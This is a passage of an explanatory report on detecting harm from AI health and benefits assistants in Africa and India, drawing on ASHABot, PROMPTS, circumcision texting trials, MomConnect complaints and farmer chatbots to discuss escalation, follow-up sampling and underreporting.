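*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) tested this arrangement for 107 days in Rajasthan with 20 ASHAs and 15 supervisors. The assistant couldn't answer 264 clinical questions, about 16% of those it received. It sent the supervisors 6,915 requests to take a question, and they accepted 1,491. Only 19 of the 264 questions received an agreed answer.

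A supervisor took 31 hours on average to reply, and the combined answer took 59 hours to reach the ASHA, who had usually looked elsewhere by then. Supervisors sent no replies after 5 pm. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers*, which describes a later stage with 869 ASHAs, says combined answers come back "within hours". It gives no average, so the process may have improved or the description may overstate its speed.

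The supervisors had understandable reasons to ignore the prompts. They weren't paid to answer, and some found the questions too basic. One feared others would judge her if she admitted on record that she didn't know something. Many questions left out essential facts, such as whether a dose was for the mother or the baby, and the system gave supervisors no way to ask. One supervisor didn't answer a question about walking in pregnancy because the advice depended on the woman's risk, and a wrong answer could do harm.

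This arrangement is unsuitable for emergencies. Requiring three replies protects against one supervisor's mistake, but it delays the answer until the third reply arrives. The system also spread its prompts, about 26 for each question, across the 15 supervisors, so no single supervisor was responsible for answering. For urgent cases, one paid nurse should be responsible for the question, be able to phone the health worker, and have a doctor to call when she is unsure. The operator should also promise in writing that answering "I don't know" will never count against her.

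### Strong trust in the assistant's answers

At first, ASHAs tested the assistant with questions they could already answer, but they gradually stopped checking. When it disagreed with a supervisor, they were more inclined to believe the assistant. Its welcome messages named the state health ministry as a partner, and one ASHA said that "whatever the government says is correct".

This trust may often be justified, but it means the operator can't rely on health workers to report errors. In a pilot, field staff judged 9 of 299 answers inaccurate. At the same rate, about 40 of the roughly 1,350 automatic answers in the main test would have been wrong, though repairs after the pilot may have reduced the number. Of the 18 ASHAs interviewed, only one described answers that conflicted with what she knew. She gave two examples, and the assistant was right both times. When the assistant asked whether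 an answer was helpful, 96% of responses were "yes".

A trusted assistant can also keep incidents from reaching supervisors. One ASHA told the researchers that she had mixed up two babies' vaccines in a crowded session. She asked ASHABot, which said that each baby could have the missed vaccine the next month. She felt relieved, and said that otherwise she would have kept visiting the homes to make sure the children were well. The advice may have been correct, but someone should have checked on the babies after the vaccination error.

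Ramjee and colleagues sensibly kept the conversations private from supervisors so that ASHAs could ask freely. An operator can preserve that privacy and still have an independent clinician read every question that describes a mistake. The clinician can arrange care for the patient without reporting the worker to her manager.

One answer can also reach many people. An ASHA played a reply about protecting newborns from heat to 16 or 17 colleagues. The same ASHA used another answer to reassure two women about a contraceptive injection, and both had it the next morning. In *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a study of a training chatbot for ASHAs, two of the 20 participants suggested playing the chatbot's voice to reluctant relatives. So if an answer is wrong, the operator should send a correction to all the health workers, not only the one who asked.

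### Should staff check every answer?

A person who knows the area can catch errors that a model misses. Fast Forward gives the example of a pregnant woman in Kenya who writes "my baby is not playing". She means that she can't feel the baby move. A Kenyan nurse would recognise the danger, but a model without local training may take the message as a question about a newborn's development.

Drafts from a model can help staff too. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries* (2025), clinicians in Nigeria rated 1,080 replies to patients and preferred those that health workers had written with ChatGPT's help to those they had written alone. This supports giving nurses a draft, but it doesn't show how much a nurse improves on the model's own reply.

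Checking a draft reply takes time, and correcting a poor one can take longer than writing a new one. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes this problem in a US study that drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. Women also have to wait for the review, and reviewers who approve nearly everything may stop reading closely.

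Whether staff can check every draft depends largely on the volume of messages. If each check took one minute, Noora Health would need about three and a half shifts a day to check drafts for the 50,000 questions it receives each month. PROMPTS would need 31 shifts a day, more than twice as many as its nurses now work.

A small service should check every answer, and so should a larger one during the first weeks in a new language. After that, the operator can automate one topic at a time, as long as nurses' audits find few errors on that topic. Answers about doses, violence or a possible danger sign should still go through a nurse.

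Operators should be especially careful when they automate more topics to shorten a queue. In 2024, slow replies from the PROMPTS helpdesk, which received the questions the model couldn't answer confidently, led mothers to send their questions again. Jacaranda trained the model on more topics, and waiting times fell. But nurses then no longer answered the questions the model had found hardest, so auditors should read more of the model's answers to those questions than to any others.

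### When the referral fails

A woman can reach a clinic and still get no treatment. PROMPTS asks mothers about missing supplies and poor care, and Jacaranda shares the results with clinics every month and with county governments every quarter. These results help with planning, but a nurse making a referral needs to know what the hospital has at that moment. She should phone first and record any shortage so that the next nurse sees it. Treatment also depends on staff skills. Odero reports in *PROMPTS and EmONC Mentorship* that Kenyan maternity staff score about 50% on average in tests of emergency care for mothers and newborns.

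Transport can fail too. Hamilton describes a new mother with a headache, fever and bleeding who lived two hours from the nearest hospital by public transport. The nurse should ask "How will you get there, and can you pay?" before ending the call. An operator without an ambulance partner can keep a list of local drivers and a small fund for fares. *Designing and Implementing an Innovative SMS-based alert system (RapidSMS-MCH) to monitor pregnancy* describes a health ministry system in Rwanda that let community health workers report danger signs by SMS and forwarded ambulance requests to the nearest vehicle point. These workers can also visit a patient whose phone is off.

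Jacaranda's nurses make follow-up calls. They phoned the woman in Hamilton's account to check that she had received treatment, and *Helpdesk Stories* describes a call a couple of days after a referral that also covered the quality of care. These are single cases. The only figure for the whole service is Odero's report that nine in ten referred women sought care. It comes from a survey of users referred in late 2020, when PROMPTS was making about 500 referrals a month. Gavi repeats the 90% figure but attributes it to a randomised trial. However, the trial by Vatsa and colleagues found no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs. The survey and trial results could both be true if most of the referred women would have sought care anyway.

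The 90% also depends on who answered the survey. Suppose a service refers 500 women and reaches 300 of them, of whom 270 say they went. That is 90% of those reached, but the share of all referred women who went could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, depending on how many of the other 200 went. The operator should report all three groups: 270 who went, 30 who didn't and 200 unknown.

Helpdesk staff who have to meet a target for closed cases will be tempted to close the 200 whose outcomes are unknown. Jacaranda tracks the share of incoming messages resolved, according to Williams, and closing cases after three failed calls would improve a figure like this without helping anyone. A woman may not answer because she has died or is still in hospital, so in an emergency the shift lead should ask the hospital or send a health worker to her home before closing the case.

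## Asking users later whether something went wrong

Many harms appear only after a conversation has ended. The helpdesk phones the women it refers to a clinic but has no reason to phone a woman the assistant told to rest. The operator has to write to her again to learn what happened. In *active follow-up*, the operator sends users a short message to ask whether all is well, a nurse questions anyone who reports a problem, and staff trace the people who don't answer.

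The best evidence comes from programmes in southern Africa that circumcise men to lower their risk of catching HIV. Nearly all the men heal well, but guidelines tell them to come back for several checks, which takes up nurses' time and costs the men travel money and wages. Researchers therefore tried replacing the visits with text messages, which nurses handled without a language model. The men all had a fresh wound that a nurse could examine to check a complaint, whereas an assistant's users ask about many different things. The rates below therefore don't apply to assistants, but the lessons about asking and tracing do.

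### Two trials and a rollout

In a trial in Zimbabwe, 362 men received a text at 8 am on each of the 13 days after surgery that read, "Are you experiencing any bleeding, swelling, pus, pain, redness or wound opening?" They answered 1 for yes or 0 for no. A nurse contacted those who answered 1 and told them to come in if necessary. Another 359 men had the usual visits, and the researchers asked both groups to return on day 14 for an examination. In *Usability and acceptability of a two-way texting intervention for post-operative follow-up*, Feldacker, Holeman and colleagues (2020) report confirmed complications that needed treatment in 1.88% of the texting group (only six men) and 0.84% of the other group.

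A larger trial in South Africa gave a similar result. Feldacker, Pienaar and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the Evidence on the Safety and Efficiency of 2-Way Text Messaging*, confirmed complications in 11 of 477 men who texted (2.3%) and 5 of 494 in routine care (1.0%), a difference that chance could explain. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that texting doesn't find appreciably fewer complications than visits do.

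Before the day-14 examination, staff had found ten complications in the texting group and one in routine care. The examination found one more in the texting group and four more in routine care. Because the researchers assigned men to the groups at random, both groups probably had similar numbers of complications, and routine care was slower to find them. Texting may not explain the whole difference, because the men who texted had also seen photographs of complications before they went home, and COVID-19 disrupted the routine visits.

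Asking people about their symptoms also creates work. In the South African trial, 55% of the men who texted reported a possible problem at least once. Nurses filled in 649 reports, 50 of which led to a referral for an examination. In 32 of those cases the man came within three days, and staff confirmed four complications.

In 2023 the researchers introduced texting into routine services at six South African sites. *Strengthening evidence for text-based telehealth in post-operative care* (Feldacker, Fabens and colleagues, 2025) reports confirmed complications in 15 of 2,493 patients who texted (0.60%) and 5 of 3,914 who had routine visits (0.13%). Chance is unlikely to explain the difference this time, but patients chose whether to text, and about 76% of those who chose texting attended urban clinics, compared with 36% of the others. People who live near a clinic can more easily have a worrying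 wound examined, with or without texting.

Because the sites began offering texting at different times, patients can be compared before and after it became available, whether or not they chose to use it. Staff confirmed complications in 2 of 1,436 patients before texting was available (0.14%) and in 20 of 6,407 afterwards (0.31%). That difference could be due to chance. But only 38% of patients took up the offer, so this comparison would understate any real effect of texting. Together, the three studies make it likely that texting finds complications that routine visits miss, but they don't establish how many.

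Only 9 of the 15 patients with complications in the rollout had reported a possible problem by text. Of the other six, three had no recorded reply and three had replied without mentioning a problem. Staff diagnosed four of the 15 after day 14, when the scheduled messages had stopped.

### Fewer harms, or fewer harms found?

Zimbabwe made texting part of its routine service in 2021. One nurse at the health ministry read the messages from 32 sites, monitored up to 500 patients a day, and referred men to their local clinic. The service didn't require a final examination. *Transitioning a digital health innovation from research to routine practice* (Marongwe, Wasunna and colleagues, 2022) compares the first ten months of routine texting with the earlier trial.

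| | Zimbabwe trial | Zimbabwe scale-up |
|---|---|---|
| Men who received texts | 362 | 5,084 |
| Replied at least once | 92.5% | 71.0% |
| Reported a possible complication | 156 (43%) | 630 (12%) |
| Had a recorded visit, leaving out the trial's final examination | 82 (23%) | 66 (1.3%) |
| Confirmed complications | 6 (1.9%) | 4 (0.08%) |

At the trial's rate, the scale-up should have produced about 97 complications. The trial was small, so its true rate could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 3.6%, but even 0.7% would mean about 36 complications.

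Marongwe and colleagues conclude that texting remained safe. Men in routine care during the same months had a similarly low complication rate, 6 in 17,417. All four men in the texting group with confirmed complications had exchanged texts with the nurse before their diagnosis. Staff also traced the 1,475 men who hadn't replied by day 8, reached all but 66, and recorded no complications among the 1,475. The researchers infer that most of these men didn't reply because they had nothing to report, but accept that clinics may have underreported complications.

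The other explanation is that *ascertainment* fell, meaning that the programme found and confirmed a smaller share of the harms that occurred. This would lower the number of recorded harms even if just as many people came to harm.

Several figures suggest that staff found a smaller share of complications during the scale-up than in the trial. In the trial, 156 men reported a possible complication and staff confirmed six. At that ratio, staff would have confirmed about 24 cases among the 630 men who reported one during the scale-up, but they confirmed four. The nurse referred 64 men to a clinic, and only 32 went. Another 34 came without texting first, so 66 men had a recorded visit. The programme therefore couldn't have confirmed 97 complications through those visits, even if all 66 men had one.

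The low rate in routine care is little reassurance, because those men depended on the same clinics and paper forms. Their rate had also fallen, from 0.84% in the trial to 0.03%. Silence did not reliably mean good health either. Staff decided that 20 (1.4%) of the silent men they reached needed care, close to the 1.8% of men who replied whom the nurse had referred. None of those 20 was recorded as having a complication, although the programme's definition covers any complication that needs treatment. Some may have needed only a check.

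*Trust but verify* (Marongwe, Gonouya and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of the same programme, shows how complications can go unrecorded. The programme had reported a complication rate of 0.3% over three years. In 2017, experts sat in on 585 follow-up visits at six busy sites and found complications in 27 patients, or 4.6%. That rate doesn't apply to the men in the scale-up, because 22 of the 27 were boys aged 14 or under and only one was an adult. But the gaps in the records could affect patients of any age. Clinicians said they had treated infections with antibiotics and not written them down, because they felt confident managing them. At one site, the clinic's register listed five complications over three months, while the national database listed none.

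*Need for improved detection of voluntary medical male circumcision adverse events* (Brito, Korn and colleagues, 2019) studied 16 clinics in Mozambique that had reported complications in 0.15% of patients over a month. The rate was 0.67% in the patients' files, and 1.4% after adding infections suggested by antibiotic stock records. When experts observed 167 follow-up visits, they found complications in 6% of patients, again mostly young boys. The clinics' own staff had correctly diagnosed all of those cases, so training them to recognise complications would not have fixed the underreporting.

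Better surgery or healthier patients may explain part of the fall in Zimbabwe, but probably not a rate 24 times lower within about three years. The programme probably found only a fraction of the complications, though it is less likely to have missed the severe ones, since a man who is bleeding heavily will usually seek help. Examining 400 randomly chosen men on day 14 would have given strong evidence of whether the programme was missing complications. About eight of them would have had a complication at some point if the trial's rate still applied, and probably none if the reported rate was correct.

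When recorded incidents fall, an operator should check whether it is still putting as much effort into finding them. It should report each monthly count of harms alongside the number of people asked, the number who replied, the number staff traced and the number a clinician examined. If replies drop by a quarter and incidents drop too, nobody should report the service as safer.

The scale-up did reveal one problem that routine visits had missed. Twenty-three men texted or asked for a call between days 9 and 40 because their stitches hadn't dissolved. None had a serious complication, but the reports led staff to check the supplies, and they found surgical packs close to or past their expiry date. In the same way, an assistant's operator might trace a group of minor complaints to a common cause, such as an outdated guideline in the assistant's library.

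### What a nurse can tell over the phone

A nurse who takes a report by phone has to judge how serious the problem is without seeing the patient. *Feasibility and validity of telephone triage for adverse events* (Ashengo, Grund and colleagues, 2014) compared such judgments with later examinations. During a 2011 circumcision campaign in Eswatini, then called Swaziland, trained nurses ran a free 24-hour hotline. They followed written decision charts and sent callers with moderate or severe complications to a clinic.

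The comparison covers 89 callers whom a clinic later diagnosed with a complication of some kind.

| | Clinic found it moderate or severe | Clinic found it mild |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse on the phone judged it moderate or severe | 43 | 9 |
| Nurse on the phone judged it less serious | 19 | 18 |

The nurses recognised 43 of the 62 more serious cases (69%). They judged 52 cases to be more serious and were right about 43 of them (83%). When they judged a case to be less serious, they were wrong about half the time, though some of those wounds may have got worse between the call and the examination.

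These figures probably overstate the hotline's accuracy. The table leaves out anyone whom a nurse reassured and who never went to a clinic, so it can't show whether the reassurance was right. It also leaves out callers who went to a clinic and turned out to have no complication, who would have counted as false alarms. The nurses diagnosed about 150 moderate or severe complications by phone, but only 52 of the callers they flagged appear in the comparison.

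Of the 184 patients the clinics saw with moderate or severe complications, 122 had never called the hotline. The hotline had correctly identified 43 (23%), and its nurses had misjudged the other 19. Better decision charts could have helped only with those 19. A service that waits for people to complain will have the same problem, which is the main reason to write to them first.

### WelTel's weekly question

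WelTel, a text-messaging service in Kenya, asked a vaguer question over a much longer period. Every Monday, clinic staff texted "Mambo?" (Swahili for "How are you?") to people starting HIV treatment. Patients had 48 hours to answer "Sawa" (fine) or "Shida" (a problem), and staff phoned everyone who reported a problem or didn't reply. *Effects of a mobile phone short message service on antiretroviral treatment adherence* (Lester, Ritvo and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial of the service with 538 patients. Patients answered "Sawa" 7,812 times and "Shida" 391 times, so about one answer in 20 reported a problem.

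After a year, treatment had suppressed the virus in 57% of the patients who received texts and 48% of the others. The texts also appeared to help patients take their pills, since 62% of those who received them took nearly all their pills, compared with 50% of the others. But the pill-taking percentages count everyone with missing data as having failed. Among patients with complete data, 91% in both groups took nearly all their pills. The difference in viral suppression remained among patients with test results, though only narrowly.

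A later trial with 600 pregnant women who had HIV found no benefit from weekly texts. *The effect of an interactive weekly text-messaging intervention on retention* (Nordberg, van der Kop and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the women who received the texts were still in care 18 months after giving birth, compared with 69% of the others. The clinics already phoned women in both groups who missed an appointment, and visited those who still didn't come, so the texts had less to add. Phone tracing was also weak, because if a woman didn't reply to a text and then didn't answer one call, staff didn't try again until she failed to reply to another weekly text.

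Both trials show that a clinic can keep asking a weekly question for a year or more, and that people will use a one-word answer to request help. Because the trials measured treatment and attendance, they don't show how many problems the question caught.

### Whom to ask, and when

An operator should follow up with everyone whose message the system flagged as urgent, even if a nurse overrode the flag. It should also follow up with a random sample of everyone else, because any emergency the system missed will be among the people it didn't flag. The sample should include people whose questions never got a reply. Software should select the sample, since staff would tend to pick people who are easy to reach.

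Flagged and unflagged users need separate harm rates. Suppose a service has 10,000 users in a month and flags 700 of them. It follows up all 700 and finds that 28 came to harm. It also follows up 500 of the 9,300 unflagged users and finds that 4 did. Adding the groups together gives 32 in 1,200, or 2.7%, which is far too high for the service as a whole. The 4 cases represent about 74 among all unflagged users, so the total is about 102 in 10,000, or 1.0%. Nearly three-quarters of the harm would be among unflagged users, even though their rate was 0.8%, compared with 4% for flagged users. An estimate based on four cases is rough, but an operator that followed up only flagged users would have no estimate for the rest.

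When to ask depends on the subject. Among men who texted in the South African trial, staff found 7 of the 11 complications within a week, but in the rollout half the complications were found on day 11 or later. The times below are a starting point for the clinical lead to adjust, and these follow-up questions are in addition to the helpdesk's calls to confirm referrals.

| Conversation | Whom to ask | When |
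|---|---|---|
| Flagged as urgent | Everyone | Days 3 and 14 |
| Any other health question | Random sample | Days 3 and 14 |
| A question during pregnancy | The same people again | Two weeks after the due date |
| A question about a grant or benefit | Random sample | One week after the deadline or payment date |

Asking every day, as the circumcision programmes did, would be too much for most users. In the Zimbabwe trial, about 70% of the men replied on day 2 and only half on day 13.

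### What to say

The first message should be short and shouldn't reveal what the user asked about. For example: "This is Mama Line. How are you since you last wrote? Reply GOOD if all is well, PROBLEM if not, or CALL for a nurse to phone you. Replies are free." In English this takes 147 characters, so it fits in one SMS. Word replies are safer than number replies. The circumcision texts opened with "How are you?" and used 1 to report a problem, so a hurried reader could have sent 1 to say he was fine.

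Asking about specific symptoms helps because a woman may not think of a baby that moves less than usual as a "problem". But if she shares her phone, a list of symptoms can reveal her condition to others who use it. The service can wait until she replies before asking about the danger signs for her stage of pregnancy. The rule against calling back about violence, HIV or abortion without a safe time also applies to these messages.

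The follow-up questions should be fixed texts that clinicians have approved. Any answer other than a clear "good" should go to a nurse, because none of these studies tested a language model in the nurse's role. The nurse should ask what happened after the assistant's reply, what the user did, and whether anyone examined her. Asking whether the reply was helpful is much less useful, because a woman can be grateful for advice that put her in danger.

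After the call, a clinician should read the original conversation and judge separately whether the user came to harm and whether the assistant contributed to it, because a woman can lose a pregnancy even after receiving good advice. Given the results from Eswatini, the nurse's opinion over the phone shouldn't count as confirmation that someone is well. If there is any doubt, the nurse should send the user for an examination and ask afterwards what the clinic found. On WhatsApp, a photo of the clinic card may be enough.

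Nurses should also phone perhaps one in 20 of the people who answer "good". In the South African rollout, three patients with complications had replied to the texts without reporting a problem.

### Tracing people who don't answer

Staff should first check whether the message arrived, since they can't infer anything about the user's health from a failed delivery. They should also look for replies from unfamiliar numbers. In Zimbabwe's scale-up, 69 men answered from phones that weren't in the system, and nobody could link their replies to a patient.

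If the message did arrive, the service can send it again the next day at a different hour. After 48 hours without an answer, a nurse should try phoning at least three times over several days. If someone who reported a danger sign still can't be reached, the next step is to contact the person she named at enrolment or send a community health worker to visit. Zimbabwe's programme used phone calls and home visits to reach 96% of the men who had not replied, so thorough tracing is possible even in a large service.

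Visiting everyone in the random sample who hasn't replied would usually cost too much. If 60 of the 500 still haven't replied, the operator can choose 20 of them at random and try hard to find them. Choosing the 20 who live nearest would save on travel but would leave out the people most likely to have had trouble reaching a clinic. People who don't reply can also differ from those who do in other ways, such as age. In the Zimbabwe trial, men aged 18 to 20 replied on about two fewer days than older men. The results should list anyone staff never reach as "unknown".

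### Channel rules and cost

On WhatsApp, the day-3 question will usually need an approved template in each language, but once the user replies, the nurse can ask questions without a template for the next 24 hours. People who use the service through USSD should get the question by SMS. People who can't read need a recorded call that lets them press a key to ask for a nurse.

Replying should be free for the user. In the Zimbabwe trial, sending a text cost about five US cents, and each man received a $5 phone card at the end. During the scale-up, men paid for their own replies, which may be one reason fewer of them answered. SMS replies were free in the South African rollout, but patients who chose WhatsApp used their own data.

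Staff time costs much more than the messages. Suppose the operator sends one question to the 1,200 people in the earlier example, and 840 reply, 126 of them to report a problem. At five cents a text in each direction, the messages cost $102. If nurses spend ten minutes on each person who reports a problem and five minutes on each of the 360 who don't reply, they need 51 hours, or between six and seven shifts. Home visits would add to this.

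In the circumcision programmes, texting saved money because it replaced visits. Feldacker and colleagues put the saving in Zimbabwe at about $2 per patient. Most of an assistant's users would never have had a follow-up visit, so the whole procedure is an extra expense for the operator. If the operator can't afford all of it, it should drop the day-14 question for most users before dropping the random sample, which is the only part designed to find emergencies the system missed.

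## Using complaints and official records to find errors

Most operators have enough staff time to make follow-up calls to only a sample of users. A complaints line is open to everyone, and a single complaint can reveal a fault that affects thousands of people. If the assistant explains benefits, the operator can also compare its answers with the government's later decisions about who qualified.

### How MomConnect handles complaints

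A woman registered with MomConnect in South Africa can complain about her clinic in a free text message. In the service's early years, staff at the national health department logged the complaint and sent it to a coordinator in her province or district, who passed it to the clinic. The district and clinic had ten days to investigate, fix the problem and report back. If they missed the deadline, the national helpdesk sent reminders and then took the matter to the province. A complaint counted as resolved once managers had investigated it, acted if necessary and told the woman the result.

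By the end of January 2016, about 17 months after its launch, South Africa's MomConnect service had 583,929 registrations, 690 complaints and 4,173 compliments. *The MomConnect mHealth initiative in South Africa* reports that managers resolved 74% of the complaints. Problems in the health system, such as medicines running out, made up 42%. Another 29% concerned services, including long waits, and 22% concerned staff.

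Women's complaints that clinics had no iron tablets led two provinces to improve how they reordered medicines. Managers also dealt with individual health workers who had shouted at patients.

The ten-day limit seems to have had little effect. MEASURE Evaluation's *Assessment of the Effectiveness of the MomConnect Helpdesk* (2018), which included interviews with six provincial and district coordinators in August 2017, found no sign that coordinators handled complaints on time. One provincial coordinator didn't know the time limit, and none of the six had been trained to handle complaints. They mostly forwarded complaints and left the clinic to investigate itself, though they were more involved in sensitive cases, such as the death of an unborn child.

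In a random sample of 481 English messages from late 2016 and 2017, the median time to a first reply was about four hours. For 32 messages that reported mistreatment at a clinic, the median was 13 hours, although with so few messages a difference that large could be due to chance. Staff answered 23 of the 32 with a standard text saying that they would log the complaint. In three cases they told the woman to go back to the clinic that had mistreated her.

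The South African National Department of Health now offers an automated chatbot as well as the staffed helpdesk. A chatbot could acknowledge every complaint within seconds without solving any of them, so an operator should measure the time until someone fixes the problem and tells the user.

### Why one complaint per thousand users says little about harm

MomConnect's 690 complaints amount to about 1.2 for every 1,000 registrations. If only harmed women complained, this could mean that 1% of the registered women (about 5,800) were harmed and about 12% of those complained, or that 10% (about 58,000) were harmed and about 1.2% of those complained. The number of complaints alone can't show which is closer to the truth.

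Before a woman complains, she has to notice that something went wrong, know that she can report it, and think that reporting is safe and worth the effort. She knows if she waited four hours at a clinic, but she may never learn that a reply gave her the wrong dose. Users' own complaints also leave out women who died. Xiong, Kamunyori and Sebidi (2018), in *The MomConnect helpdesk*, found that only about 8% of registered users had ever used the helpdesk for any purpose.

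The 690 complaints were also about clinics. They wouldn't measure harm from MomConnect's own advice even if every dissatisfied woman had written in.

The ratio of compliments to complaints doesn't by itself show whether clinics are improving. MomConnect had six compliments for every complaint by January 2016, and between four and five by March 2017. *Pregnant women and mothers happy with MomConnect* (Health-e News, 2019) reported ten. Clinics may have become worse and then better, but the ratio would also change if staff labelled messages differently or the service asked for feedback more often.

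An operator shouldn't set a target for reducing complaints. If it advertises the complaints line on the radio and complaints double, it may just be hearing about more of the existing problems. Complaints are more useful as leads for finding other errors. If one woman reports that the assistant sent her to a clinic that had closed, staff should search the log for everyone else it sent there.

### Who reports problems, and whether officials respond

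*When Does ICT-Enabled Citizen Voice Lead to Government Responsiveness?* (Peixoto and Fox, 2016) compared 23 digital platforms that people use to report problems or make demands of their governments. Seven had a high response rate, generally meaning that officials acted on at least half of what people sent. Most of the others had little or no response. In Kenya, for example, officials resolved none of the 3,000 reports sent to the Huduma platform.

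In all seven of the successful cases, the government ran the platform or was a partner in it. Government involvement wasn't enough by itself, because some other partnerships with government failed. Several of the high ratings rely on the platforms' own figures. Lungisa, in Cape Town, reported on its website that 98% of complaints had a solution, but that figure doesn't show how many of the people who complained agreed.

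MajiVoice, which handles complaints about water companies in Kenya, is an example of a working system. Staff attach each complaint to a work order and can track it until someone does the repair, and a regulator can take legal action against companies that miss their standards. About three-quarters of complainants came in person, 21% phoned, and fewer than 3% used SMS or the internet. An assistant that takes complaints only in the chat would probably miss many people, so clinics and local offices should accept complaints too.

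The people who most need help may not use a platform, even one with many users. U-Report, a UNICEF service that polls young Ugandans by SMS, had more than 299,000 registered users. Of those taking part, 47% had some university education and a quarter worked for the government. Peixoto and Fox cite an evaluation that found no systematic evidence that U-Report affected policy.

The Pakistani province of Punjab contacted users of public services directly to reach people who wouldn't complain. It made more than six million calls, and about 15% of people responded. Officials took about 6,000 administrative actions as a result, mostly warnings. But some of the staff whose work was under review had entered false or incorrect phone numbers for the people they served. An operator that gets phone numbers from clinics should check whether any clinic's numbers fail unusually often.

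Uganda's mTrac has a free SMS line for anonymous complaints about health services. According to UNICEF's *mTrac*, a helpdesk at the health ministry sorts the messages and forwards most of them to district health teams, which have two weeks to close each case. The system automatically sends cases that miss this deadline, and any that involve a crime, to a separate monitoring unit in the president's office. From 2012 to 2016, the line received almost 15,000 reports that officials could act on. Districts responded to 70% within two weeks, and the monitoring unit closed 93% of the rest.

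On those figures, only about 300 cases remained open. But UNICEF supports the programme, and "responded" and "closed" don't show whether the medicine arrived or the nurse came back to work. UNICEF also reports that patient satisfaction rose from 46% in 2009 to 69% in 2015. mTrac launched only in 2011 and went national in 2013, so other changes could explain some or all of that rise.

*Can Text Messages Improve Local Governance?* (Grossman, Platas and Rodden, 2017) reports less favourable results from a randomised trial of U-Bridge, a similar Ugandan service that let people in Arua district text local officials free of charge. The researchers divided the area into 48 groups of villages, each around a health centre, and introduced the service in half of them. People sent more than 10,000 messages in 14 months. About 3,000 were relevant to public services, and only about 700 contained enough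 detail for an official to act.

Close to 9% of the men surveyed had sent a message, compared with 1.5% of the women. The researchers found that phone access didn't explain the gap. Women were about half as likely as men to have heard of the service, and those who had heard of it were still less likely to use it. People with some secondary education were four times as likely to use it as those without.

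Most of the users surveyed said they usually heard back, but only 38% were satisfied. Officials often told them to contact a lower level of government, which left them to pursue the complaint themselves. Grossman and colleagues found no significant overall improvement in services. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Text Messaging Platform on Government Services in Uganda* describes early gains in schools and water supply that later disappeared, and no gains in health.

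These results suggest that an operator should forward each complaint itself to someone with the authority to fix the problem. It should also read complaints alongside the random follow-up sample, which is less likely to leave out women and less educated users.

### When people fear the body they complain to

Users in Arua told the researchers that people who complained openly could be shunned or get worse services. Staff at health centres confirmed this and described people being refused care after criticising it. The fear is reasonable where there is only one clinic, or where a farmer depends on the same village official for every future application.

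Sending a complaint straight to the clinic, as MomConnect did, can put the woman who made it at risk. Removing her name may not protect her if she describes a birth last Tuesday night and the clinic had only one that night. Before forwarding a complaint, the helpdesk should ask for her consent and remove identifying details. It should send complaints about staff to the district rather than to the staff member's manager. For common problems such as long waits, it can combine several complaints into a monthly report.

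If a complaint is fully anonymous, nobody can ask the sender for missing details or tell them the result. U-Bridge avoided this problem by showing officials a case number instead of the sender's phone number and letting them reply through the system. An assistant's operator can do the same and keep the record linking cases to phone numbers at the helpdesk. Grossman and colleagues also suggest showing people at public meetings what officials see on their screens, because anonymity encourages people to complain only if they believe in it.

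People should also be able to complain to a body outside the organisation. *Mapping the Multiple Health System Responsiveness Mechanisms in One Local Health System* describes how a complaint in South Africa can go from the clinic to the district or province and then to national bodies such as the Health Ombud. In practice, complaints often don't follow these steps, and people commonly go to the national media instead. For mTrac, the outside body is the president's office, which has power over the health ministry but may frighten anyone whose complaint is political.

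Complaints about the assistant raise the same conflict of interest for the operator. When a user sends a fixed word such as WRONG, the system should forward the last exchange to a person without using the language model, and that person shouldn't report to the developers. If the assistant replies to the complaint, it may repeat the error more persuasively.

### Assistants for benefits and farming

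Kisan e-Mitra answers questions about PM-KISAN, India's cash payments to farmers. Apolitical's *Kisan e-Mitra* says the government launched it in September 2023 so that farmers could get answers without an intermediary or a trip to an office, which can cost a day's earnings. By December 2025 it had answered more than 9.3 million queries and was handling over 8,000 a day in 11 languages, according to India's Press Information Bureau. TelecomTalk later reported a total of over 9.5 million queries from more than 5.3 million farmers.

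None of these counts measures whether the answers were right. *AI grievance redressal for PM-Kisan beneficiaries nationwide*, a page by Wadhwani AI, the non-profit that improved the assistant, says the assistant "resolved" over 3 million grievances for more than 290,000 farmers. That is about ten grievances per farmer, so the figure probably counts every answered question as a resolved grievance. Some farmers may have asked repeatedly because the first answers didn't help. An independent evaluation of the answers is hard to find, if one has been published.

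In February 2026 the agriculture minister launched a broader service, Bharat-VISTAAR. Farmers can phone its voice assistant, Bharati, to ask about ten national schemes, including PM-KISAN and crop insurance, according to Firstpost. Agri Times' *AI revolution for farmers begins with Bharat-VISTAAR* says they can also register complaints on the platform. The service began in Hindi and English. In November, Telangana's state government moved to offer it in Telugu, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026). The service is too new for there to be much evidence on its accuracy.

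Jugalbandi, a WhatsApp chatbot launched in India in 2023, covered many more schemes, with over 170 in its first version according to Thoughtworks, a contractor on the project. Users sent a text or voice message in their own language, and the software searched government information that was often available only in English. Thoughtworks also says that India's IT ministry later adopted the platform. The original chatbot may no longer be running. A copy of its code, published as OpenNyAI's *Jugalbandi Chatbot*, has "deprecated" in its name, which means developers no longer recommend using it. Evaluations of Jugalbandi's answers are as hard to find as evaluations of Kisan e-Mitra's.

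Ulangizi gives farmers in Malawi advice over WhatsApp in Chichewa and English, and accepts photos of diseased crops. The non-profit Opportunity International tested it with 150 users in early 2024 and published its own study, *Farmers Get Agricultural Information Through Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It designed the service for support agents, who advise farmers in person. Each agent reaches about 150 farmers, according to TechAcute's *Ulangizi*, so one wrong answer about a pesticide could spread across a whole area. The service was still in use in 2025, according to Mshale's *How AI is helping some small-scale farmers weather a changing climate* (2025), but its status in 2026 is unclear.

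Errors about benefits are easier to trace than errors in farming advice, because a crop can fail for many other reasons. If the assistant wrongly tells a farmer that he qualifies, he may pay for photocopies and a bus fare before the office rejects his claim. If it gives the wrong deadline, he may apply too late. If it leaves out a required document or doesn't mention that applying is free, he may pay a middleman to handle the claim, and no official record will show the fee. Staff making follow-up calls should therefore ask whether anyone charged him.

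The hardest error to find is telling someone who qualifies that he doesn't. He never applies, so the office has nothing to reject.

### Matching answers with later decisions

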